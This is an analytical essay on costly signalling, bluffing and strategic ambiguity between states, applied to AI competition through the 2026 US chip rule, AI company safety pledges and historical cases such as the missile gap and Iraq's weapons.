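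The state can send a fleet to the island at a cost of 4. If this convinces the rival, a resolved government ends up with 6, which beats the 1 it would get by fighting. An unresolved government would end up with −1, so it keeps its fleet at home. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types act differently and so reveal themselves. Any cost between 3 and 9 would have the same effect. At a cost of 2, an unresolved government would gain by sending a fleet too. When both types act alike, which game theorists call pooling, the rival learns nothing.

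### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. One is sinking costs, as with the fleet, where the state spends the money whatever happens next. The other is tying hands, where a leader makes sure they will suffer later if they don't follow through, usually by making a public promise that voters will remember.

Suppose the government vows in public to defend the island, and would then lose support worth 3 if it backed down. Even an unresolved government would now fight if challenged, because fighting (−2.5) is better than backing down (−3). The government loses nothing by making the vow if the rival stays away. But if the rival is more determined than it looked, the vow leads to a war that an unresolved government would otherwise have avoided. This fits Fearon's general result that leaders do better on average by tying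 their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send one and then back down when challenged. He acknowledged that this logic seems to fail in some real cases. One reason may be that military signals usually have two effects. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money straight away and also improves the odds of winning a war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* includes both effects in its model and finds that leaders can bluff.

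Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that Fearon's two mechanisms belong to a set of four. The four differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The payment depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs, such as building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Reducible costs, such as building bomb shelters, which reduce the state's losses if it goes to war |
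| **Paid later** | Instalment costs, such as running the base every year | Tied hands, such as a public promise that would embarrass a leader who broke it |

Instalments can add up to more than the initial outlay. Quek estimated that the United States pays about $260 million a year to maintain a single NATO nuclear base, while the special facilities for nuclear weapons at existing airbases cost $384 million in total. But a government can often stop paying instalments, so an observer has to guess how long the payments will continue.

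Reducible costs may explain why some gestures that require little sacrifice are taken seriously. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy moved the families of American personnel out of the Guantanamo base. This did not help the United States win a war, but it meant that fewer Americans would be at risk in one. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement. His proposal can't be attributed to that report alone, because he also learned at about that time that American forces had gone on high alert.

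Quek then tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over territory. The country had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
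| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Reducible costs were the only one of the four kinds for which readers found a threat with a low cost more credible than one with no cost. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable, because the threat with no cost is the same in all four experiments, yet its score ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore had a larger effect than a high sunk cost did.

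Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They classed public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Their examples of instalment costs include tools that track the chips in data centres, and their examples of reducible costs include investment in interpretable models.

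The starting definition covers only signals that leave the sender worse off if it backs down, so it excludes sunk costs, which the sender bears either way. Some of the examples may also fail to distinguish one type of sender from another. A company might build a testing facility simply because it wants better products, and a careless company could want those as much as a careful one.

### When the dishonest side has more to gain

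Most of this theory is about threats, but a state that leads in AI may need to reassure a frightened rival instead. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why reassurance is harder than showing resolve:

- A state that is growing stronger will be more willing to fight later, which makes its threats more believable. It will also be freer to do as it likes later, which makes its present good behaviour less so.
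- Friendly gestures often leave the sender exposed to attack, so even honest states hesitate to make them. This makes it easier for a hostile state that also holds back to pass as an honest one.
- The other side may not know which issue lies behind a friendly act, and a hostile state can cooperate on matters that it cares little about.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest adapt Fearon's 1997 model to show how far the reversal goes. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its rival, B, can attack before A is ready or wait and hope that A will hold back. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side loses 5 in an early war. If B waits and A overrides B's sovereignty, B loses 50, an aggressive A gains 20 and a restrained A gains nothing. If A holds back, neither side gains or loses.

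| | A is restrained | A is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to A if B attacks early | −5 | −5 |
| Payoff to A if B waits and A does as it likes | 0 | 20 |
| Value to A of B's trust | 5 | 25 |

A restrained state would pay up to 5 to be trusted, and an aggressive one up to 25. The aggressive state would therefore pay any sunk cost that the restrained state would. A gesture that cost 10 would even be evidence that its sender was aggressive, because only an aggressive state values trust that highly. In the island example, a high cost deterred the dishonest government because the honest one had more to gain from being believed. Here the aggressive state has more to gain, so a high cost deters the honest one instead. Instalments fail for the same reason, since A pays them however it uses its lead.

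A penalty imposed only if A exploits its lead works better, because a restrained state never expects to incur it. If the penalty is 15, an aggressive state accepts it, wins B's trust, exploits its lead and still gains 5. At 20, it gains nothing by exploiting its lead, so it holds back. Both types accept a penalty of 20, so B cannot tell which type it faces, but B can safely wait because both will keep the promise.

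The two types reveal themselves only if the penalty is at least 25 and the aggressive state dislikes an unused lead so much that it would prefer an early war. Suppose it expects to lose 8 by holding back, because B would catch up and threaten it in turn. With a penalty of 26, it would lose 6 by exploiting its lead and 8 by holding back, but only 5 in an early war. It would therefore refuse the penalty, and B would learn its type and attack. No penalty can keep the peace with such a state. With a less fearful state, a penalty of 20 keeps the peace, even though B never learns which type it faced.

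### Why the penalty may shrink

The model assumes that a penalty of 20 will still be worth 20 when A has to decide. Patell and Guest's main doubt about this assumption is what they call the power shift problem. A state with a decisive advantage cares less about its reputation, and AI may also have made it so rich that a sum that looks enormous today seems trivial. Public promises are especially weak because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States appears to benefit.

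They also describe a type shift problem. A government that is restrained when it makes a promise may have become aggressive, or lost an election, by the time it has the power to break that promise. B would lose 5 in an early war and 50 if A turned on it later. If p is the chance that A becomes aggressive and exploits its lead, B waits only if 50p is at most 5, so p can be no higher than 10%.

That limit applies when B relies on A's good character. A penalty of 20 would also restrain a new government, unless its leaders valued dominance at more than 20. A change of leaders therefore weakens signals that reveal intentions more than it weakens penalties that change incentives.

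Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures in the near term. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike. This requirement would need careful wording, because a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, and an attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

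Some of these measures could frighten the rival they are meant to calm. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules for secret weapons derived from AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close.

### Deposits and closed options

The United States could attach a material penalty to breaking its promise by placing something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would keep or destroy it if the United States broke the promise. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the parties could make it as large as they needed.

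In practice, the states would have to agree when to return the deposit, since an aggressive state could wait until it got it back and then attack. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to deposit AI chips. The United States would place them in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. It could leave them there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation.

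The size of the deposit is harder to settle. An amount that Congress would approve might be too small to restrain a state made rich by AI, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A state strong enough to overrun its rival might also be strong enough to take its deposit back. If the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, the attacker would have to strike both places at once.

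A foreclosure guarantee goes further and removes the option of exploiting the lead. It might rely on AI systems that lack the abilities an attack would need, or that refuse to help with one even when their operators ask. B would have to believe that the declared systems had these limits, that nobody could retrain them and that no undeclared system existed. The guarantee would also have to cover later systems that the current ones helped design, and weapons that came out of ordinary research.

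Other versions build the limits into weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as an attack, and each would have a reason to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A geographical limit is easier to agree on, because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

Reiter (2025) suggests that states will resist all such arrangements. He argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states rarely tie their hands, even in the Cold War crises that made the idea famous, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. His reason applies less directly to a promise of restraint, which cannot drag anyone into a war. But a government that wants to keep its options open is unlikely to let another country hold its best chips. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very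 unlikely to accept their more drastic proposals today.

### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest reply that the problem is hardest in a case that may never arise, where B is certain that AI can produce a decisive advantage and that A is on course to get one. A would then have to bring B's estimate of the chance that it would use that advantage for conquest down to 10%, the threshold above which B would rather attack. But B may doubt all three points. If B puts each at 50%, taking the earlier ones as given, the chance that A overruns it is 12.5%. A's signals would then only have to lower the last estimate from 50% to 40% to remove B's reason to attack.

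The signals may also need to hold only temporarily. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs confidence in A's restraint only until it does.

How much this helps depends on what B thinks it has to lose. If B rated the loss of its sovereignty at 500 instead of 50, it would attack at any risk above 1%, and the same doubts would not stop it. Patell and Guest's case is therefore stronger when the rival fears a serious setback than when it fears for its survival, which is the danger they set out to reduce.

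### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

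The rule is a somewhat credible sign that Washington is determined to limit China's access to compute, because it is public and American companies may lose sales. It also hurts friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

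These are mostly instalment costs, and Washington can stop incurring them. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January 2027, and that officials will consider licence applications case by case. Beijing could not easily tell how generous those officials were being. It also has a recent precedent for a reversal, because the new rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of chip controls that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and that the United States never enforced.

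Beijing also had to work out who was sending the signal. The Commerce Department's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this wording as evidence of a split between agencies. The timing also suggested a domestic explanation. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). That executive used to lead Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

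In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi a friend and made light of the allegations about Huang. He also appeared to distinguish between denying China the most advanced chips and letting American companies keep selling it less advanced ones, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. That distinction fits the rule, but his tone was much softer.

Such a mixture may reveal little about policy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Beijing initially sees an even chance that the curbs will still be in force in a year. It thinks Washington would issue such a rule 80% of the time if it were set on keeping the curbs, and 40% of the time if it were ready to trade them away, perhaps to have something to trade. The rule then raises Beijing's estimate to 67%. Suppose Beijing also thinks Washington would make friendly remarks 50% of the time if it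 were set on keeping the curbs, and 80% of the time if it were ready to trade them away. The remarks then lower the estimate to 56%.

Beijing learns more about how Washington makes decisions. According to the same Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times carried, Chinese officials see divisions in the administration behind the curbs, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials should negotiate with the friendlier parts of his team and hold off on reimposing controls on rare earths. A president who seems to restrain his own officials can benefit from this, whether or not he planned it.

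The impression of a split also weakens threats. Yoder points out that a threat works only if the other side believes that giving in will avert it. If Beijing suspects that another department will impose new curbs whatever Trump promises, it has less reason to offer him anything for lifting the current ones.

The rule does not show that the United States would use a lead with restraint. Beijing may also take it as evidence that the lead is coming, which would make reassurance harder. In the earlier example, if B raised its estimate that A was on course for a decisive advantage from 50% to 70%, the overall danger would rise from 12.5% to 17.5%. A would then have to bring the last estimate down to about 29%, instead of 40%, to keep B from attacking.

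### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

AI companies also sent signals in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

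Anthropic took the largest risk of the three, because it accepted a burden that its competitors might have declined to share. OpenAI risked less by matching it, because Anthropic had already agreed to the same burden. Musk's post did not commit him to any burden.

Unlike sunk costs in Patell and Guest's model, an embedded evaluator burdens a dishonest company more than an honest one. Both companies give up staff time and some secrecy, but a company hiding a dangerous result also risks exposure. This advantage disappears if the company can choose a friendly evaluator, keep its riskiest work elsewhere or prevent the evaluator from publishing.

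Outsiders could see whether a company had admitted evaluators, and expelling them would attract attention. A company that gradually narrowed their access would be much harder to catch. The penalty for breaking the pledge is mainly a loss of reputation, so it is largest for the breach that is easiest to see. A contract that let the evaluators announce any reduction in their access would help outsiders notice gradual restrictions too.

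Beijing may take notice of such pledges, because it does not always separate American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power. But evaluators who find a model safe to release learn nothing about what a president would do with it.

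On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

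Appointing an auditor and a committee is a small expense for companies of this size, and a careless company could sign as readily as a careful one, so the six signatures reveal little about the companies that signed. Outsiders can check that a committee exists, but they cannot tell whether the controls work unless the auditor publishes its findings. A company that broke the accord would face whatever penalties its customers, the public and the president chose to impose, and a president's attitude can change as easily as any other government's. The choice of auditor could reveal more than the signature, because a company with weak controls has more to lose than one with strong controls by appointing an auditor with full access and the freedom to publish.

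## Overstating a capability or leaving it in doubt

A party that cannot send a costly signal may still claim to be strong and hope that nobody tests the claim. The bluff can succeed even against a listener who knows that many claims of strength are false, because challenging a true one may lead to heavy losses. A party can also refuse to say whether it is strong and rely on the other side's doubt to keep it safe.

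### How often to bluff

Suppose a government demands a concession and claims to have a weapon that would make resistance hopeless. The claimant is strong, meaning it has the weapon, with probability 0.2. The listener loses 1 by conceding. If it challenges the claim, it loses 3 when the claimant is strong and nothing when the claimant is weak.

If every weak claimant bluffed, the listener would learn nothing from a claim. It would lose 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 on average by challenging and 1 by conceding, so it would challenge everyone and the bluffs would fail. If no weak claimant bluffed, the listener would concede to every claim, and a weak claimant would gain by bluffing. In equilibrium, weak claimants bluff half the time. Out of 100 claimants, the 20 strong ones and 40 of the 80 weak ones then make the claim, so one claim in three is true. The listener loses 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average by challenging,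 the same as by conceding, so it is indifferent.

How often the listener challenges claims depends on the bluffer's payoffs. If a successful bluff gains 1 and a failed one loses 1, the listener has to challenge half of all claims to stop weak claimants from bluffing more. If a failed bluff loses 4, the listener has to challenge only one claim in five. The harsher penalty doesn't make weak claimants more honest, however. They would still bluff half the time, because that rate depends on the listener's losses.

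The claimant's reputation does change how often weak claimants bluff. If p is the probability that the claimant is strong, weak claimants bluff with frequency 2p/(1 − p), which is 22% at p = 0.1. Once p passes one third, they all bluff and the listener concedes to everyone. A country that has just surprised the world with a real achievement can therefore get away with more false claims.

Now suppose the listener can photograph the claimant's bases after hearing the claim. The photographs expose some bluffs and never cast doubt on a true claim. A bluffer again gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 by being caught.

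| Bluffs that the photographs expose | Weak claimants who bluff | Unexposed claims that the listener challenges | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.6 |
| 25% | 67% | 33% | 0.6 |
| More than 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.2 |

Evidence reduces bluffing only when it is good enough. If the photographs expose 25% of bluffs, they reassure the listener, who then challenges fewer of the unexposed claims, and this makes bluffing more attractive. If they expose more than 50%, a weak claimant would lose on average by bluffing even if the listener conceded to every unexposed claim, so it stops bluffing. The penalty for being caught now also affects whether a weak claimant is honest. If that penalty were 4, photographs that exposed just over a fifth of bluffs would be enough to stop the bluffing.

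### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These successes made the claims that followed easier to believe. By early 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was saying that his country had begun mass production of the missiles. That November he told journalists that a single factory had made 250 in a year, with hydrogen warheads. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could boast of making missiles like sausages when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

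The R-7 was a poor weapon. It needed an enormous launch pad and hours of preparation, and its liquid oxygen boiled away, so it could not stand ready for long. Soviet planners built very few and waited for a better design.

American intelligence agencies knew little of this. In August 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in service during 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. These figures described what Soviet industry could build, but many politicians treated them as a forecast. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 claiming that the United States was falling behind. As late as June 1961 the agencies' joint estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, though the air force thought there were more and the navy thought there were hardly any.

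American U-2 aircraft had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a deployed missile force, but they had covered too little of the country to settle the argument. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights. In August the first successful Corona satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In September 1961, after a year of such missions, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The actual force was smaller still, with four R-7 launch pads at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and perhaps two more at the test range.

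On 21 October 1961, while Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, US deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. He published no photographs to support this, but Khrushchev already knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had, so a sign that Washington knew it too was enough. Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's head of intelligence, later wrote that the government also briefed allies it knew Soviet agents had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same thing from its own spies.

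The speech made the bluff useless, but it did not cause Khrushchev's retreat over Berlin, since he had dropped his deadline for a settlement four days earlier. A year later he put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the long-range missiles he lacked.

The bluffing example leaves out the most important American response, which was to arm. Suppose the listener can spend 0.8 on weapons that protect it against a strong claimant. Conceding and challenging would each leave it 1 worse off, so it buys the weapons. The bluffer gains nothing and then faces a stronger rival, which will not disarm when it discovers the bluff. Soon after taking office, Kennedy sped up production of Minuteman missiles and the submarines that carried Polaris missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 656 Polaris missiles.

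Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. But the missile gap cannot explain the whole build-up. Most of it came after September 1961, when the agencies knew the gap was false, and the air force and its supporters in Congress wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk of a disaster.

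### The missile-defence test of 1984

While Khrushchev exaggerated the number of his weapons, the US Army planned to exaggerate how well one of its weapons worked. In 1983 it began testing the Homing Overlay Experiment, an interceptor meant to destroy a nuclear warhead in space by crashing into it. The first three attempts missed, but the army announced that the fourth, on 10 June 1984, had hit its target. By then President Ronald Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a much larger missile defence programme that critics called Star Wars, and the hit seemed to show that part of it could work.

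In August 1993 *The New York Times* reported that the success was a fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, scientists from the project told the newspaper that the army had rigged the fourth test to keep Congress paying. Former officials said Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, had approved a programme to deceive the Soviet Union. Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny it. One officer said the programme was not designed to deceive Congress but had been misused.

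The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government spending for Congress, examined the records and reported its findings in GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994).

| Allegation | GAO's finding |
|---|---|
| The army planned to deceive the Soviet Union | Confirmed for the first two tests |
| The plan changed the results | Rejected |
| The fourth hit was a fake | Rejected: the records indicate that the interceptor found and struck the target with its own heat sensor |
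| The army made the target easier to find | Confirmed: the target gave off about 110% more infrared radiation than the army had first proposed, which GAO considered reasonable for an experiment |
| The Defense Department deceived Congress about the fourth test | No evidence found, though the department had not told Congress about the brighter target |

The army had put an explosive charge on the target. If the interceptor narrowly missed, the crew would set off the charge to make it look to Soviet observers like a hit. In the first two tests the interceptor missed by too much for the trick to be convincing, and the army abandoned the plan before the third.

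According to GAO, the army hoped to influence arms control talks as well as to deceive the Soviet Union. No fake explosion took place, so none can have changed those talks. Former officials told *The New York Times* that the wider deception programme had led the Soviet Union to waste tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures, but they were judging their own success. Soviet leaders did worry about missile defence. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev insisted on confining the work to laboratories, Reagan refused, and the talks broke down. By then Soviet leaders knew that Reagan had announced the programme, Congress had funded it and one real interception had taken place. Nobody has shown that deception made them more worried.

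It would also have been hard to deceive only the Soviets, because Congress was watching the same tests. An explosion that fooled the Soviet military would have fooled Congress too, unless the Pentagon had secretly told its members the truth. Congress eventually put about $30 billion into the Strategic Defense Initiative, and legislators who suspected that a faked test had led to that spending asked for the inquiry.

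### Iraq and deterrence by doubt

Khrushchev and the US Army both wanted a rival to believe in a particular capability, but a government may prefer to leave its rivals unsure. The usual example is Iraq before the American-led invasion of 2003. *Regime Strategic Intent* explains Iraq's behavior this way. It is part of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after the invasion. The report is usually called the Duelfer report, after the group's head, Charles Duelfer.

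The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's capability in weapons of mass destruction was essentially destroyed in 1991 and that it had no militarily significant stocks of them by the mid-1990s. Saddam Hussein's main aim after 1991 was to end the United Nations sanctions, so he had to convince weapons inspectors that he had disarmed. But he also feared Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988, and that the threat of them had kept American forces out of Baghdad in 1991. He told his interrogator that a blow to the wrist or elbow could disable a strong arm, by which he meant that inspectors might show Iran where to strike.

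According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam Hussein thought it too dangerous to reveal clearly that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were gone. His government told inspectors that it had none but obstructed their work, which suggested that it did. The report concludes that the regime never resolved this contradiction, and that the contradiction helped to destroy the regime.

### When ambiguity pays

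Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, asked when it makes sense for a country to leave its arsenal in doubt. In their model, a small power, B, decides whether to try to build advanced weapons and then whether to admit inspectors. A big power, A, decides whether to attack. B does not know whether A is a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if B is probably unarmed.

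There is also a small chance that B is reckless and might, for example, pass its weapons to terrorists. Without this possibility, every armed state would show its weapons to deter an attack, and A could conclude that any state that refused inspections was unarmed. In the model, an armed B that showed its weapons would look reckless and invite attack, so armed and unarmed states both have a reason to keep inspectors out. Real states may have other reasons for silence. Baliga and Sjöström cite Israel, whose policy of not confirming its nuclear weapons may deter enemies without provoking sanctions or a regional arms race.

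A simplified version with invented numbers shows what each side gains. A has a 50% chance of being a dove, a 40% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk. B loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 6 if it is attacked while armed. B also loses 0.6 if it runs a weapons programme, which succeeds half the time. Opportunists attack if they think the chance that B is armed is below 25%, and are indifferent at exactly 25%.

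| | B's arsenal is always revealed | B's arsenal is never revealed |
|---|---|---|
| How often B tries to build weapons | Always | Half the time |
| Chance that B is armed | 50% | 25% |
| Risk of attack if B is unarmed | 50% | 30% |
| Risk of attack if B is armed | 10% | 30% |
| B's average loss, including the programme | 3.4 | 3.0 |

When A can see everything, weapons cut the risk of attack from 50% to 10%, so B always tries to build them. When A can see nothing, the risk is the same whether or not B has weapons, so they help B only if there is a war, by reducing its losses by 4. With a 30% risk of attack and a programme that works half the time, that benefit is worth 0.6 on average, exactly what the programme costs. B therefore does equally well whether or not it tries to arm, and it tries just often enough to keep half the opportunists from attacking.

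Ambiguity can thus replace some weapons, and A may benefit too. If A is a dove or a hawk, it prefers ambiguity, because it would act the same way whatever inspectors found and would rather face an unarmed B. An opportunist may prefer inspections, because it would use the results. Baliga and Sjöström find that if B decides whether to admit inspectors based on what A says, only opportunists demand them, and a demand always makes B more likely to arm. Their result contradicts the usual view that inspections make everyone safer, but it depends on A being unable to promise not to attack once inspectors confirm that B is weak.

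Ambiguity is no longer worthwhile when weapons are cheap. If the programme in the example cost less than 0.2, B would always try to build weapons, and secrecy would only keep A ignorant. Ambiguity also raises an armed B's risk of attack from 10% to 30%, because some opportunists attack without knowing whether B is armed. In other versions of the model, these mistaken attacks are harmful enough that B prefers inspections even though A prefers ambiguity.

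### Two audiences at once

Iraq had to leave both Iran and the United States with the right amount of doubt about its military strength, because Iran was more likely to attack if it thought Iraq was weak, and the United States if it thought Iraq was strong. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, modelled this situation and found that whether ambiguity can work depends on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

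Suppose Iran would attack Iraq if it put the chance that Iraq had weapons below 30%, and the United States would attack if it put the chance above 60%. Iraq is safe as long as both estimates lie between those limits. If American leaders become more fearful and would attack at anything above 20%, no shared estimate keeps both countries from attacking, because any estimate low enough to prevent an American attack would lead Iran to attack. Iraq is also at risk if the two countries see different evidence. Iran might put the chance at 40% while the United States, with more defectors and satellite images to interpret, puts it at 80% and attacks.

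American attitudes changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Saddam did not understand how much. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, his ministers advised him to offer condolences, but he refused to make an official statement. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States would not invade, because it already had the military presence in the region that it wanted. He rated an American invasion as the most dangerous threat to his government but thought it very unlikely.

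An open declaration might not have saved Saddam Hussein, because Iraq had already lost its credibility by lying. Iraqi leaders had hidden weapons after 1991 and then secretly destroyed them without keeping records. Each later admission confirmed that earlier denials were false. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that the leadership could not get the sanctions lifted either by revealing more or by continuing its denials. Officials who did not understand or follow their leaders' instructions made the problem worse.

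Helfont (2023) argues in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that, contrary to the Duelfer report's explanation, Saddam never used ambiguity as a deterrent. Scholars have found no trace of the strategy in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records. The general who named it "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew his claim and said that Western news reports had influenced him. In the late 1990s, Saddam told a closed meeting of his leadership that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

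Other motives could explain the obstruction. Helfont cites work by Gregory Koblentz on the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam from coups and had also run the early concealment of weapons. Fully explaining that concealment would have meant opening the agency to inspectors, whose mission American intelligence had penetrated, at a time when Washington wanted Saddam gone. Iraqi officials also snatched back an air force document about the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, they feared that Iran would use such evidence to claim reparations. Inspectors were right that Iraq was still hiding something, but it was not hiding weapons.

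Neither body of evidence is complete. The Duelfer report relies heavily on prisoners who faced prosecution and had reasons to blame Saddam, and it acknowledges that he never discussed deception as a policy. A strategy he kept to himself would leave no documents, but his government recorded its high-level meetings almost obsessively, so the lack of documents is stronger evidence against such a strategy than it would be for most governments. His remark about the screw does not rule the strategy out, because a leader can tell his colleagues the truth while leaving foreigners in doubt. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of captured records and interviews which reports that Saddam rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought this would encourage an attack.

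The safest reading is that Iraq's conduct created ambiguity about its weapons and that Saddam saw some advantage in this, but that he probably did not plan it as a strategy. The danger in a negotiation is much the same whether or not the ambiguity is deliberate, because a government that obstructs inspectors to protect its secret police or to avoid paying reparations looks to outsiders like one that is hiding weapons.

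### Who leads in AI

Claims about national leads in AI combine boasts, warnings and sales arguments. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence and that Americans had just invented it. He also rejected any global regulation of the technology in that speech. A president who says his country is far ahead may reassure voters and investors, but a rival that believes him has a reason to work faster, as the United States did when it believed Khrushchev.

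Others have reasons to say that the race is close. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win, and later softened this to saying China was "nanoseconds behind". At the time, he was campaigning against American limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China. A company that wants tighter limits can also argue that America's lead is narrow and needs protecting. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at below 20%. His estimate deserves more weight than a boast because it didn't obviously help his employer, though Chinese companies can use their weakness to argue for more state support.

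Independent measurements put the American lead between what Trump's language suggests and what Huang's does. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index, found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), were four to eight months behind closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, though the institute did not compare countries.

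In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The center belongs to one of the competitors, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the results showed American dominance. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests, which makes inventing a result risky. Companies in both countries have since released much stronger models, so the figure doesn't describe the current gap.

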